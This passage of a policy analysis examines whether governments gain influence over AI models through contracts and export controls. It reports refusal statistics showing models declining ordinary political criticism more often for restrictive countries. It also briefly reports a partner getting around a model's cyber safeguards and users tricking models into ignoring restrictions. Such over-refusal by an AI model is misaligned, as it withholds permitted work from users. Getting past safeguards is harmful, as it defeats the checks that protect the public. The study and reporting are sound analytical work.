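The government project is the furthest along. Officials choose a set of regulations, and the project turns them into a form that software can read. In a hypothetical example, a rule that frozen meat must arrive with half its shelf life left becomes a test on two dates in the importer's application. The system shows whether the application passes and which rule it used, and an official makes the final decision. The first pilot is in use at the emirate's food safety authority, as Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*.

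Abu Dhabi gains access and one useful commercial term, which is local processing. The food pilot and ADNOC's service both process requests inside the UAE, so the data need not leave the country. Germany hopes to get much the same from SAP's planned service without having bought a share of OpenAI, and the term resembles OpenAI's ordinary data residency option. The food pilot was running before Stargate UAE had any confirmed capacity, so Abu Dhabi evidently didn't need a gigawatt site to get this term.

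OpenAI gains customers and a well-connected local partner that can help it find more. One of the new customers, Mubadala, founded MGX, an OpenAI shareholder, with G42. Mubadala may end up using OpenAI's models to help decide whether to put more money into OpenAI or its rival Anthropic.

The signing came four days before the news that OpenAI had closed its first $11 billion. No public evidence connects the two. If they were connected, OpenAI may have offered its engineers' time to please an investor, or the Emiratis may have bought services partly as a favour, to support a company they were about to own more of.

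### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia is following a similar plan with different partners. Its sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that the crown prince launched in May 2025. Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 processors for a project of up to 500 megawatts, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* (2025). At the Loughton ratio, those processors would need about 39 megawatts, so most of the project depended on later shipments. Humain also announced a $10 billion venture fund, which was reportedly in talks with OpenAI and xAI.

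Humain's link with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed furthest. In November 2025 the two companies announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia and for wide use of xAI's chatbot, Grok, in the kingdom. In February 2026 Humain said it had invested $3 billion in xAI. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had just bought xAI, so Humain's holding became SpaceX stock, giving it a smaller share of a larger company that Musk also controls.

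Saudi Arabia's Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42 received the same first chip allowance in the same announcement, up to 35,000 GB300s each. Abu Dhabi had a Stargate site and an investment in OpenAI, and Saudi Arabia had neither, so ties to OpenAI can't have been necessary for the licence. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both promised President Trump very large investments in the United States, $1.4 trillion in the UAE's case, and both accepted American security rules.

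Both countries also develop their own models, including Falcon in the UAE and ALLaM in Saudi Arabia. These work in Arabic and give their governments a fallback for routine tasks. But neither can replace the best American models, which the Gulf states have to get from the same few companies as everyone else.

### Capital, energy or purchases?

Energy and land are the Gulf assets that most plausibly won something other countries did not get. OpenAI paused its British project and complained about electricity prices, while Stargate UAE went ahead despite a war. Cheap power can't be the whole explanation, because G42 was also willing to build the site and probably to buy the chips. But OpenAI needed somewhere to run its models, so its decision to rent there is better evidence that it got a good offer than that it was pressured.

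Capital helped the UAE win the chips, since investment in American data centres was an explicit condition. So was the Emirati promise to cut AI ties with China, and the Trump administration was keen to export American AI in any case. The concession came from the US government, not from OpenAI or Nvidia, which had wanted to sell all along.

Purchases probably explain the local processing and the custom work for ministries and state companies, although a shareholder may get a meeting with Altman faster than an ordinary customer. If OpenAI delivers a ChatGPT tuned to the UAE government's political outlook, that would be a bigger concession than any of these, because the company's policy on national versions seems to rule it out.

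None of the three led to a documented change in how a model behaves for all users. OpenAI gave several countries access to its restricted cybersecurity tools even though they had not built it a data centre.

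## Has any government changed how a model behaves?

Some governments, including Britain's through GDS and Estonia's through AI Leap, have changed how their own version of a model behaves by writing instructions for it. There is no public evidence that a government has bought a change for all users. The most contentious case is a ChatGPT that OpenAI and G42 were preparing for the UAE government in early 2026, because its reported aims included politics as well as language.

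### Four ways to change an answer

The cheapest way for a ministry to make its chatbot more respectful about the head of state is a filter, software that checks each question before the model receives it or each answer before the user sees it. GOV.UK Chat rejects questions containing personal details this way. A list of forbidden words costs almost nothing to run, and a small model that judges each message costs a little more. A filter affects only the product it is added to. Users can often tell that their question was blocked because they get a stock message, though they may not learn why. Filters are also crude, since one that blocks the leader's name would block praise along with criticism.

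Standing instructions, like those AI Leap's staff can revise, work better for tone. The customer pays for the model to process them with every request. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models read), 1,000 tokens of instructions add $2,000 to the cost of a million requests. The instructions apply to one product, and its users don't normally see them.

The ministry may not see all the instructions either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who wrote them: a few fixed rules come first, then OpenAI's own instructions, then those of the developer (the customer who builds an app), then the user's. OpenAI can add instructions that the developer can't read. A ministry that builds an app is a developer, so its instructions override its users' but not OpenAI's.

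OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. The ministry would therefore need only an ordinary developer account to tell the model to present the head of state favourably, provided the result stayed within OpenAI's fixed rules and usage policies.

Post-training changes a model more deeply because it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The lab collects examples of the answers the customer wants, or has people or another model grade the model's attempts, then adjusts the parameters to make the desired answers more likely. Albergotti reported that OpenAI uses post-training for national versions because retraining a whole model would cost too much.

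A lab doesn't have to alter every parameter. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, it leaves the original model alone and trains a small addition. If W is one of the model's grids of numbers, the customer's version uses

W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 320,000 numbers between them, or 0.32% as many. The lab can store the addition separately and apply it for one customer, so everyone else's answers stay the same. It isn't clear whether OpenAI uses this method for countries.

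The larger expense is probably the staff who write and check the examples, and the lab must repeat much of their work when it replaces the underlying model. Users, and perhaps the government's own technicians, could find a political slant only by comparing the answers with the ordinary model's, because nobody can spot one by reading 320,000 numbers.

Changing the company's general rules has the widest reach, because the lab revises a document such as the Model Spec and trains the models all its customers use to follow the new text. Drafting a rule takes little effort, but customers anywhere may leave if they dislike it. Outsiders can compare versions of the Model Spec, though OpenAI acknowledges that the public text may omit some details.

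### What OpenAI permits in a national version

In its localisation policy of 6 February 2026, OpenAI set red lines for every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. It will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also forbids using them for manipulation, targeted or large-scale exclusion, or eroding civic participation, and it promises to protect users' privacy.

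OpenAI further promises that in products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT, localisation will not change the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user in the answer what kind of information is missing and why. It will also identify anything it adds.

Neither the rule about facts nor the duty to disclose omissions clearly covers a version built for a government. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages developers and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but doesn't require them to. The policy would therefore forbid a political slant in ordinary ChatGPT, but might allow a ministry's chatbot to have one and to leave out criticism without telling the official who asked.

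There are good reasons to give organisations this freedom. A tax office may want a chatbot that discusses only tax, and a campaign group may want help arguing one side. OpenAI adds that people can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent service. That option is less useful to a civil servant whose employer allows only the official version.

How much the red lines would prevent depends on how OpenAI interprets them. A version that helped police track down dissidents would presumably count as enabling persecution, but one that helped officials write flattering speeches about the ruling family probably wouldn't cross any of the lines. A chatbot telling citizens that their government had no serious critics might count as manipulation, but OpenAI would have to make that judgment about a customer it wanted to keep. OpenAI's later principles for national security work also restrict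 surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes national security partnership principles for government AI use*, an item on a news summary site.

### The ChatGPT for the UAE government

Semafor published Albergotti's report on the UAE version the same day OpenAI published its policy. OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that they were designing the version for the UAE government. Other people familiar with the project expected a chatbot fluent in the local Arabic dialect, possibly with restrictions on content.

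One anonymous person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still working out the details, and this account doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* repeated the claim but relied on Semafor for it.

OpenAI planned to keep offering the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE, adapted to Emirati law, and to tell users when a legal restriction affected an answer. Under that plan, the consumer policy would protect Emirati residents but might not protect officials using the special version.

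Abu Dhabi has announced several AI projects since Semafor's report, but apparently not the customised ChatGPT. Four days after the report, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) and Inception, a G42 company, agreed to develop AI tools for the emirate's administration, starting with procurement and personnel. Essaid (2026) reported in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that a senior official said the partnership with OpenAI began early in the year. The timing fits Semafor's account, but the official may have meant a different project. The state news agency's text on the four November agreements, which Gulf News carried, doesn't mention a customised ChatGPT.

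The rule-checking system in that announcement is a gain in local behaviour, but it isn't politically sensitive. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the version Semafor described. The two sides may have dropped it, or officials may be using it without any announcement.

OpenAI's sales message in the region has also moved away from specialised Arabic models. In September, its head of business customers for the Middle East and North Africa played down the need for them, saying OpenAI's general models had outperformed most specialised ones, according to Al Bayan's *«أوبن أيه آي»: دول الخليج تتبنى نهجاً يقوم على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

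Meanwhile, the Emiratis kept building their own models. Inception42 launched an Arabic model for organisations in July (Al Bayan, *«إنسبشن 42» تطلق نموذج «سراج» باللغة العربية*, 2026). In October, it and an Abu Dhabi university released Jais 3, part of a platform that can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries (Arafa, *Talking your language*, 2026). If the government wants a chatbot that reflects its politics, it can adapt one of these models without OpenAI's agreement. It could then use OpenAI's stronger models for analysis or programming, where a political line matters less.

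Estonia's adaptation is much easier to judge than the UAE's. OpenAI says it incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, and a teacher can compare the app's behaviour with both. Neither OpenAI nor the UAE has published the criteria for the Emirati version, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a gentle answer about the ruling family reflected local manners or an instruction to avoid criticism.

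### What Anthropic and Google publish

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a policy on national versions that is as specific as OpenAI's. But Anthropic has made exceptions for some government customers. In 2024 it began letting selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, while keeping its bans on censorship, disinformation campaigns and weapons design. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified material.

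Claude Gov is a clear case of a lab supplying a government with a model that behaves differently, but the customer was the United States. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced an equivalent for any middle power.

Less detail is available on how Anthropic and Google handle foreign laws against political speech. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) notes that both companies tell their customers to obey local law. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and Google has announced no comparable effort. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found it unclear what any of the AI companies do when a national law conflicts with international human rights standards.

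### How models answer questions about different countries

No published test seems to have compared a national version of a model with the ordinary one. The Oversight Board ran the closest test in March 2026, checking whether ordinary models treat some governments more gently than others.

The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place, they picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. For each target, they wrote seven requests, such as a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, and a yes-or-no opinion on whether to support the target. They put each request to ten models five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, and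 received 13,524 answers. An automatic classifier labelled the refusals, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a sample.

The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Most of the gap came from some of the models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
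|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

When asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both permissive and restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but less likely to recommend joining protests against the restrictive ones, often because of the danger to the protester.

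Purchases explain these results poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, although Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It also refused all five against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, although Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investment in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro refused all five against the king of Cambodia, a country that is unlikely to be one of Google's most valuable customers. Grok 4 Fast refused none, but it came out before Saudi Arabia's Humain invested in xAI, so its results aren't evidence of whether the investment had any effect.

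More likely, the models learned about the laws from their training data, or safety training made them cautious about requests that could endanger someone. The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, and the models' own explanations don't help. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it made no flyers against any political figure, yet it wrote all five against Donald Trump.

Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the critical requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5% respectively. (The Board's Taiwan figures for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models don't match its main results, apparently because of mislabelled rows.) China's sensitivity about Taiwan may have affected what the models learned. If so, the Chinese government influenced an American model without being its customer, perhaps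 unintentionally.

The test can't show what people in Riyadh or Bangkok see, because the researchers sent every request in English from Australia, switched off the cloud companies' extra filters, and used the underlying models instead of consumer apps. The sample did not include the UAE.

To test a national version directly, researchers could ask it and the ordinary version of the same model the same questions in the same language. If the answers were independent, about 70 from each version would usually be enough to detect a gap as wide as 14% versus 34%, while a gap of 10% versus 15% would take about 700 from each. Outsiders normally can't use a chatbot reserved for officials, but a government that wanted to reassure people could let a university run the test.

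### Local law or protection from criticism?

A democratic government has good reasons to want a model to respect its laws. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial. Its parliament passed the ban, its courts can review it, and newspapers can argue that it goes too far. If a lab follows that law at a German ministry's request, it is respecting a decision that voters can change.

In a country where insulting the ruler is a crime, a request to respect local law can be a request to silence criticism. A lab would use the same filter or post-training to meet that request as to comply with any other local law. It can't tell the two kinds of request apart just by checking whether a law exists, because 160 countries still have criminal defamation laws, according to UNESCO figures that the Oversight Board cites. Many of them don't enforce those laws against critics of the government, so a lab that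 followed every such law to the letter might block criticism of politicians that the police would ignore.

OpenAI's disclosure rule partly protects users, because someone who is told that material was removed for legal reasons knows to look elsewhere. But an answer can be slanted without omitting any topic. It can describe a minister's successes at length and mention a corruption case in half a sentence. OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts would forbid this in ordinary ChatGPT, but a government's own version could do it without telling the reader.

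A government also doesn't need to be a customer to restrict consumer ChatGPT. The Model Spec limits what localisation may change but makes an exception for legal compliance, so a state can pass a law and ask OpenAI to apply it. Social media companies have often met such demands by blocking content only in the country concerned. A lab can do the same with little effect on its business elsewhere, although it may prefer to leave a small market if the restrictions are severe.

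Albergotti doubts that governments will control chatbots as well as they controlled social media. Users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and they can run small open-weight models on their own phones. Most people probably won't bother, so a slant in the official chatbot could still affect what they believe. The slant could also affect policy if officials used the chatbot to brief ministers and its answers left out what the government's critics were saying.

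### Has a purchase changed a model for everyone?

None of the Model Spec changes that OpenAI has publicly explained is a concession to a government customer. OpenAI says it revises the document in response to public feedback, problems its staff find, new safety policies and new products. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several parts of the company approve the final text. The global affairs team, which oversees OpenAI for Countries, is among the contributors. A government's complaint could therefore reach the people who write the rules, but readers comparing the published versions could not tell who asked for a change.

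OpenAI's localisation rules may be the closest thing to a general policy that government buyers helped bring about. When OpenAI launched its country programme in May 2025, Axios called the extent of customisation one of the big open questions. By October the Model Spec had a rule on localisation, and in February 2026 OpenAI wrote that governments consistently asked for AI adapted to their countries. Their demand probably encouraged the company to write a policy, but no single buyer is known to have forced it to, and OpenAI wanted to sell national versions anyway. The policy also prohibits some things that a government might have wanted to buy.

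A government's purchase could lead to a better model for everyone without giving the government leverage. If OpenAI learned to handle Emirati Arabic better while working for the UAE, it could use the same examples to train the ordinary ChatGPT. The UAE would have caused a change in the model's general behaviour, but OpenAI already wants its models to work well in more languages. The public record is clearer for changes that followed AISI's safety tests, but AISI was testing the models rather than buying them.

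Political influence would be easier to detect if the labs published the government requests they receive. The Oversight Board recommends that they disclose requests affecting a model's answers at every stage, including training, and explain how they responded. Google, Meta and X already publish information about government requests to remove online content. A similar record for AI would show which government asked for a change and whether the lab made it. Researchers could then check whether countries that bought nothing had made the same request, and whether the lab had refused them.

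## What is a contract worth if Washington can stop the supply?

A foreign government that pays for an American model can use it only while the US government lets the lab supply it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner its two most capable models. The company withdrew both models from everyone. Ten days earlier it had announced that institutions in more than fifteen countries would get a restricted model from the same family.

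### Who got Mythos?

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, which it calls Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* named fourteen of the countries: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea.

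Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software is so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Some of the chosen organisations fit that description well. Belgium is a small country, but Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, and Euroclear, which settles securities trades, are both based there, and both got access. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea also got access.

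Spending doesn't explain the list well. Emirati and Qatari funds had put far more money into Anthropic than most of these governments could have spent on Claude, yet neither the UAE nor Qatar is among the fourteen countries named, though either may be among those the newspaper didn't name.

Alliances explain the selection better. Eleven of the fourteen countries have a defence treaty with the United States, and New Zealand shares intelligence with it. Switzerland and India have no such treaty, so an alliance can't have been a strict requirement. This explanation is hard to distinguish from Anthropic's own, because America's allies are mostly rich countries with important banks and software companies. Poor security relations with the United States probably did rule some countries out. China also produces software that hundreds of millions of people use, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there.

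Washington was involved before it issued any order. In the spring the administration objected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to expand the programme, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Anthropic also worked with US officials for several weeks before adding the new organisations. The foreign governments seem to have had less say. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company told the European Commission over a weekend that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would get the model.

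### The order of 12 June

Anthropic next released Fable 5 to the public. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as essentially the Mythos model with added safeguards. Within days, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest Mythos model. According to HSF Kramer, Lutnick gave the company 90 minutes to comply. He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

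Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Glasswing partners abroad may therefore have kept Mythos Preview but lost any prospect of getting the newer version.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read and repair some code, and that it had exposed only minor flaws,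 which other public models could also find.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let vetted American institutions use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to reach foreigners. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over its international Glasswing partners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Being an ally had helped a country get onto Anthropic's list, but it did not exempt that country from the order or give it priority when access resumed.

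### How using a model became an export

American export rules let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. The department normally changes these rules in public, but it can also write privately to one company and require a licence for a particular export, effective at once. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to cut off access to a running AI model before.

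The difficulty is that someone who asks Claude a question receives only the answer, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. The department relied partly on the "deemed export" rule, which treats an American company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the parameters might well receive the technology in this sense, but it is much less clear that a lawyer in Toronto does so by asking Fable to summarise a contract.

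Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out several reasons to doubt that the order was lawful:

- The department cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner.
- In 2016 it had explained that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.
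- The rules exempt software that a company has already distributed widely, and Fable was on public sale.

The department could answer that a foreign lab can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules don't treat handing over that version as a deemed export.

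In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thought the department had at least a plausible legal framework. He suggested that some individual answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring foreign remote access under export law, because the rules had not traditionally covered it.

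The courts have not settled the matter, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing.

### What could a foreign customer do?

Foreign customers could do very little. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, write in *Sovereign by necessity* that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Contracts usually cover a supplier's failure to deliver, but here the supplier was obeying the law and more effort would not have fixed the problem.

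Buying through a cloud company didn't help, because Anthropic had to withdraw the models from every platform that offered them. GOV.UK Chat, for example, reaches Claude through Amazon's data centres in Ireland, but their location would not have protected it. If it was still using Claude Sonnet 4, the model in DSIT's October 2025 record, it would have kept working, but only because the order did not cover that model.

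One customer, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export. The government lifted the controls a week later, long before a court was likely to rule. A lawsuit might establish the law for next time, but it is too slow to restore service within 18 days. Microsoft's promise to contest any order that suspends its European services would have the same weakness.

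Governments could ask for better terms, such as notice of a cutoff, help moving to another model, or a refund. A refund is the most realistic because it depends only on the lab, whereas no lab can promise notice when officials give it 90 minutes.

### What Washington obtained

Anthropic made security commitments before the Commerce Department removed the licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned with tighter safeguards for users worldwide. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on pre-release testing, and began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

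This was a change in general behaviour, and it comes closer to the definition of leverage than anything a middle power has obtained by buying. If Sacks's account is right, officials asked Anthropic for a change, it refused, they made refusing more damaging, and it then complied. The company would probably have improved some safeguards anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that same month that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process, but Anthropic objected that this order did not follow one.

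OpenAI agreed to limit a release without a public order. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said it did not think such vetting should become the long-term default. The government had just shut down a rival's best products, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

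An executive order of 2 June had already invited labs to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order describes this as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. In August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A lab may therefore promise a foreign buyer early access to its next model and then need Washington's consent to provide it.

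### The same government as a customer

The US government had tried to change Anthropic's rules earlier in the year, mainly by using its power as a customer. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow fully automated killing or mass surveillance of Americans. The government could do more than end its contracts. It labelled the company a supply-chain risk and proposed new terms that would let it freely use the AI tools it buys from any company.

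| Dispute in 2026 | What officials wanted | What they could do | How the company responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of Claude | Freedom to use it for any lawful purpose | End contracts; label Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Refused, and went to court |
| Fable 5 | A repair or withdrawal | Require export licences; bring criminal charges | Withdrew two models, then accepted security commitments |
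| GPT-5.6 | A limited first release | Probably the same export controls | Complied, while objecting |

The whole Pentagon contract was worth less than two days of Anthropic's second-quarter sales. But by requiring licences, the government could hit the company's sales of its best models in every country at once.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the demands differed. Anthropic objected morally to the military uses, but it already favoured strong safeguards against cyberattacks and disputed only whether Fable's were good enough. It might have resisted an export order that required it to permit automated killing. Still, the Pentagon did not get what it wanted by withdrawing its business, and a middle power has less business to withdraw.

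Some people suspected the two disputes were connected. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. But one official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The limits on GPT-5.6 also suggest that the administration's concern went beyond one company.

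### How the buyers reacted

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In Britain, the Commons science committee cited the June restrictions as an example in a July report. It warned that British researchers could lose foreign AI, space and quantum technology "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The committee asked ministers to explain how Britain would become less dependent on foreign companies and governments, and called for an "over-arching plan".

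The White House seems to have concluded instead that a country earns access by contributing something America needs. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the administration criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry and increasingly judged allies by how much they could help the United States win the AI race. The UAE had already accepted limits on its dealings with China in return for chips.

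Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate guaranteed access with Washington, much as they do for energy or weapons. They want the United States to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and provide remedies if it cuts them off. They also suggest that Washington and the labs arrange for allied cybersecurity agencies and operators of essential services to keep access to a model even when other users lose it.

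The last idea could have worked in June. The Commerce Department wrote an exemption for selected American institutions within two weeks, so it could have prepared one for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in advance. Anthropic would have needed to know exactly who was using the model, which is easier with a few hundred vetted organisations than with the general public.

A guarantee would still be hard to rely on. For years the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. A promise about AI would be open to the same doubt. American officials would be most tempted to break it when they thought a model was dangerous, and they might not be able to explain why in public.

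Allies would therefore need something to withhold if Washington broke its word. Woodward and Rogoyski mention ASML, the Dutch company that is the leading maker of the machines used to produce advanced chips. ASML gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than any amount of spending on chatbots would. That leverage would be over the US government, though, and would keep Dutch users' access to the model without giving them influence over how it behaves.

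### Trade pressure

The US government can also pressure a buyer without restricting its access to models. Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025. Like Britain's agreements with the labs, it was an informal memorandum. It covered nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common standards and exports of American AI, and companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it.

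The UK-US tech deal stalled almost at once. In *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, Megan Kirkwood (2026) attributes this to disputes over American farm products, Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax. Talks restarted in February 2026, but the tax and the safety rules remained obstacles.

The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It falls mainly on companies such as Google and Amazon, and was not designed for chatbots. But the Trump administration regards such taxes as discrimination against American companies, and has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce them.

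Britain has not given in. Keir Starmer's government came close to cutting the tax in exchange for lower tariffs but kept it. In August 2026 his successor, Andy Burnham, was willing to discuss the tax, but reportedly only about replacing it once there was a global solution. Campaigners worry that he will trade it away.

Trade pressure makes it harder for a government to use the law against an AI lab. Suppose Britain required American labs to submit their models for testing, and Washington responded with a tariff on British cars. Carmakers would lobby ministers to drop the rule, and the labs would not have to threaten anything. A large contract with OpenAI would give Britain little protection, because the US government, not the company, would decide whether to impose the tariff.

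### How much should buyers worry?

There is a good case that the June order was less alarming than it looked. Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading it as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe or any other ally. Americans lost Fable 5 too, and everyone could still use Anthropic's older models. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government itself wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

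The labs also have strong reasons to side with their foreign customers. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and the company began working to restore access as soon as it had complied with the order. Foreign buyers benefited mostly through luck, in Barry's sense, because their combined spending gave Anthropic a reason to argue for what they wanted without any of them having to threaten to leave. But their spending was not enough to prevent the order. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that regulation can override the labs' commercial interests.

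Whether a government should pay for protection depends on how long it expects the next interruption to last. The invented government pays $100 million a year for a service worth $150 million to it, so losing the service for 18 days would cost it about $7.4 million in lost use. With a one-in-ten chance of this each year, the expected annual loss is $740,000, too little to justify a backup system costing $10 million a year. A one-in-ten chance of losing the service for a whole year raises the expected loss to $15 million, which would justify the backup. A much shorter interruption would also justify it if it came during a cyberattack.

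The backup also has to be good enough. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed all the steps in one of ten attempts, while the best American models, which the testers ran with some safeguards switched off, did so in six or seven. A defender who had to replace Mythos with Kimi K3 would notice the difference, though the weaker model would often be good enough for checking logs.

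American policy could also affect the backup. In July, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that same week. The two labs may want foreign governments to keep access to Claude and ChatGPT, but they don't necessarily want those governments to have a good alternative.

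Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store an open-weight model's parameters on their own machines and keep enough computing power to run it. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors. A new American rule could stop a hosting company from offering the model, but it could not remove a copy from a server in London or Tokyo.

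## Do testing and regulation move the labs more than contracts do?

Safety testing has changed how models behave for everyone more clearly than any government purchase has. AISI has found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, and both companies have strengthened those safeguards for all users. Laws could force bigger changes. The European Union can now fine a lab far more than most government contracts are worth, but its powers are new, and few other middle powers have binding rules for general-purpose models.

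### How AISI gets models before release

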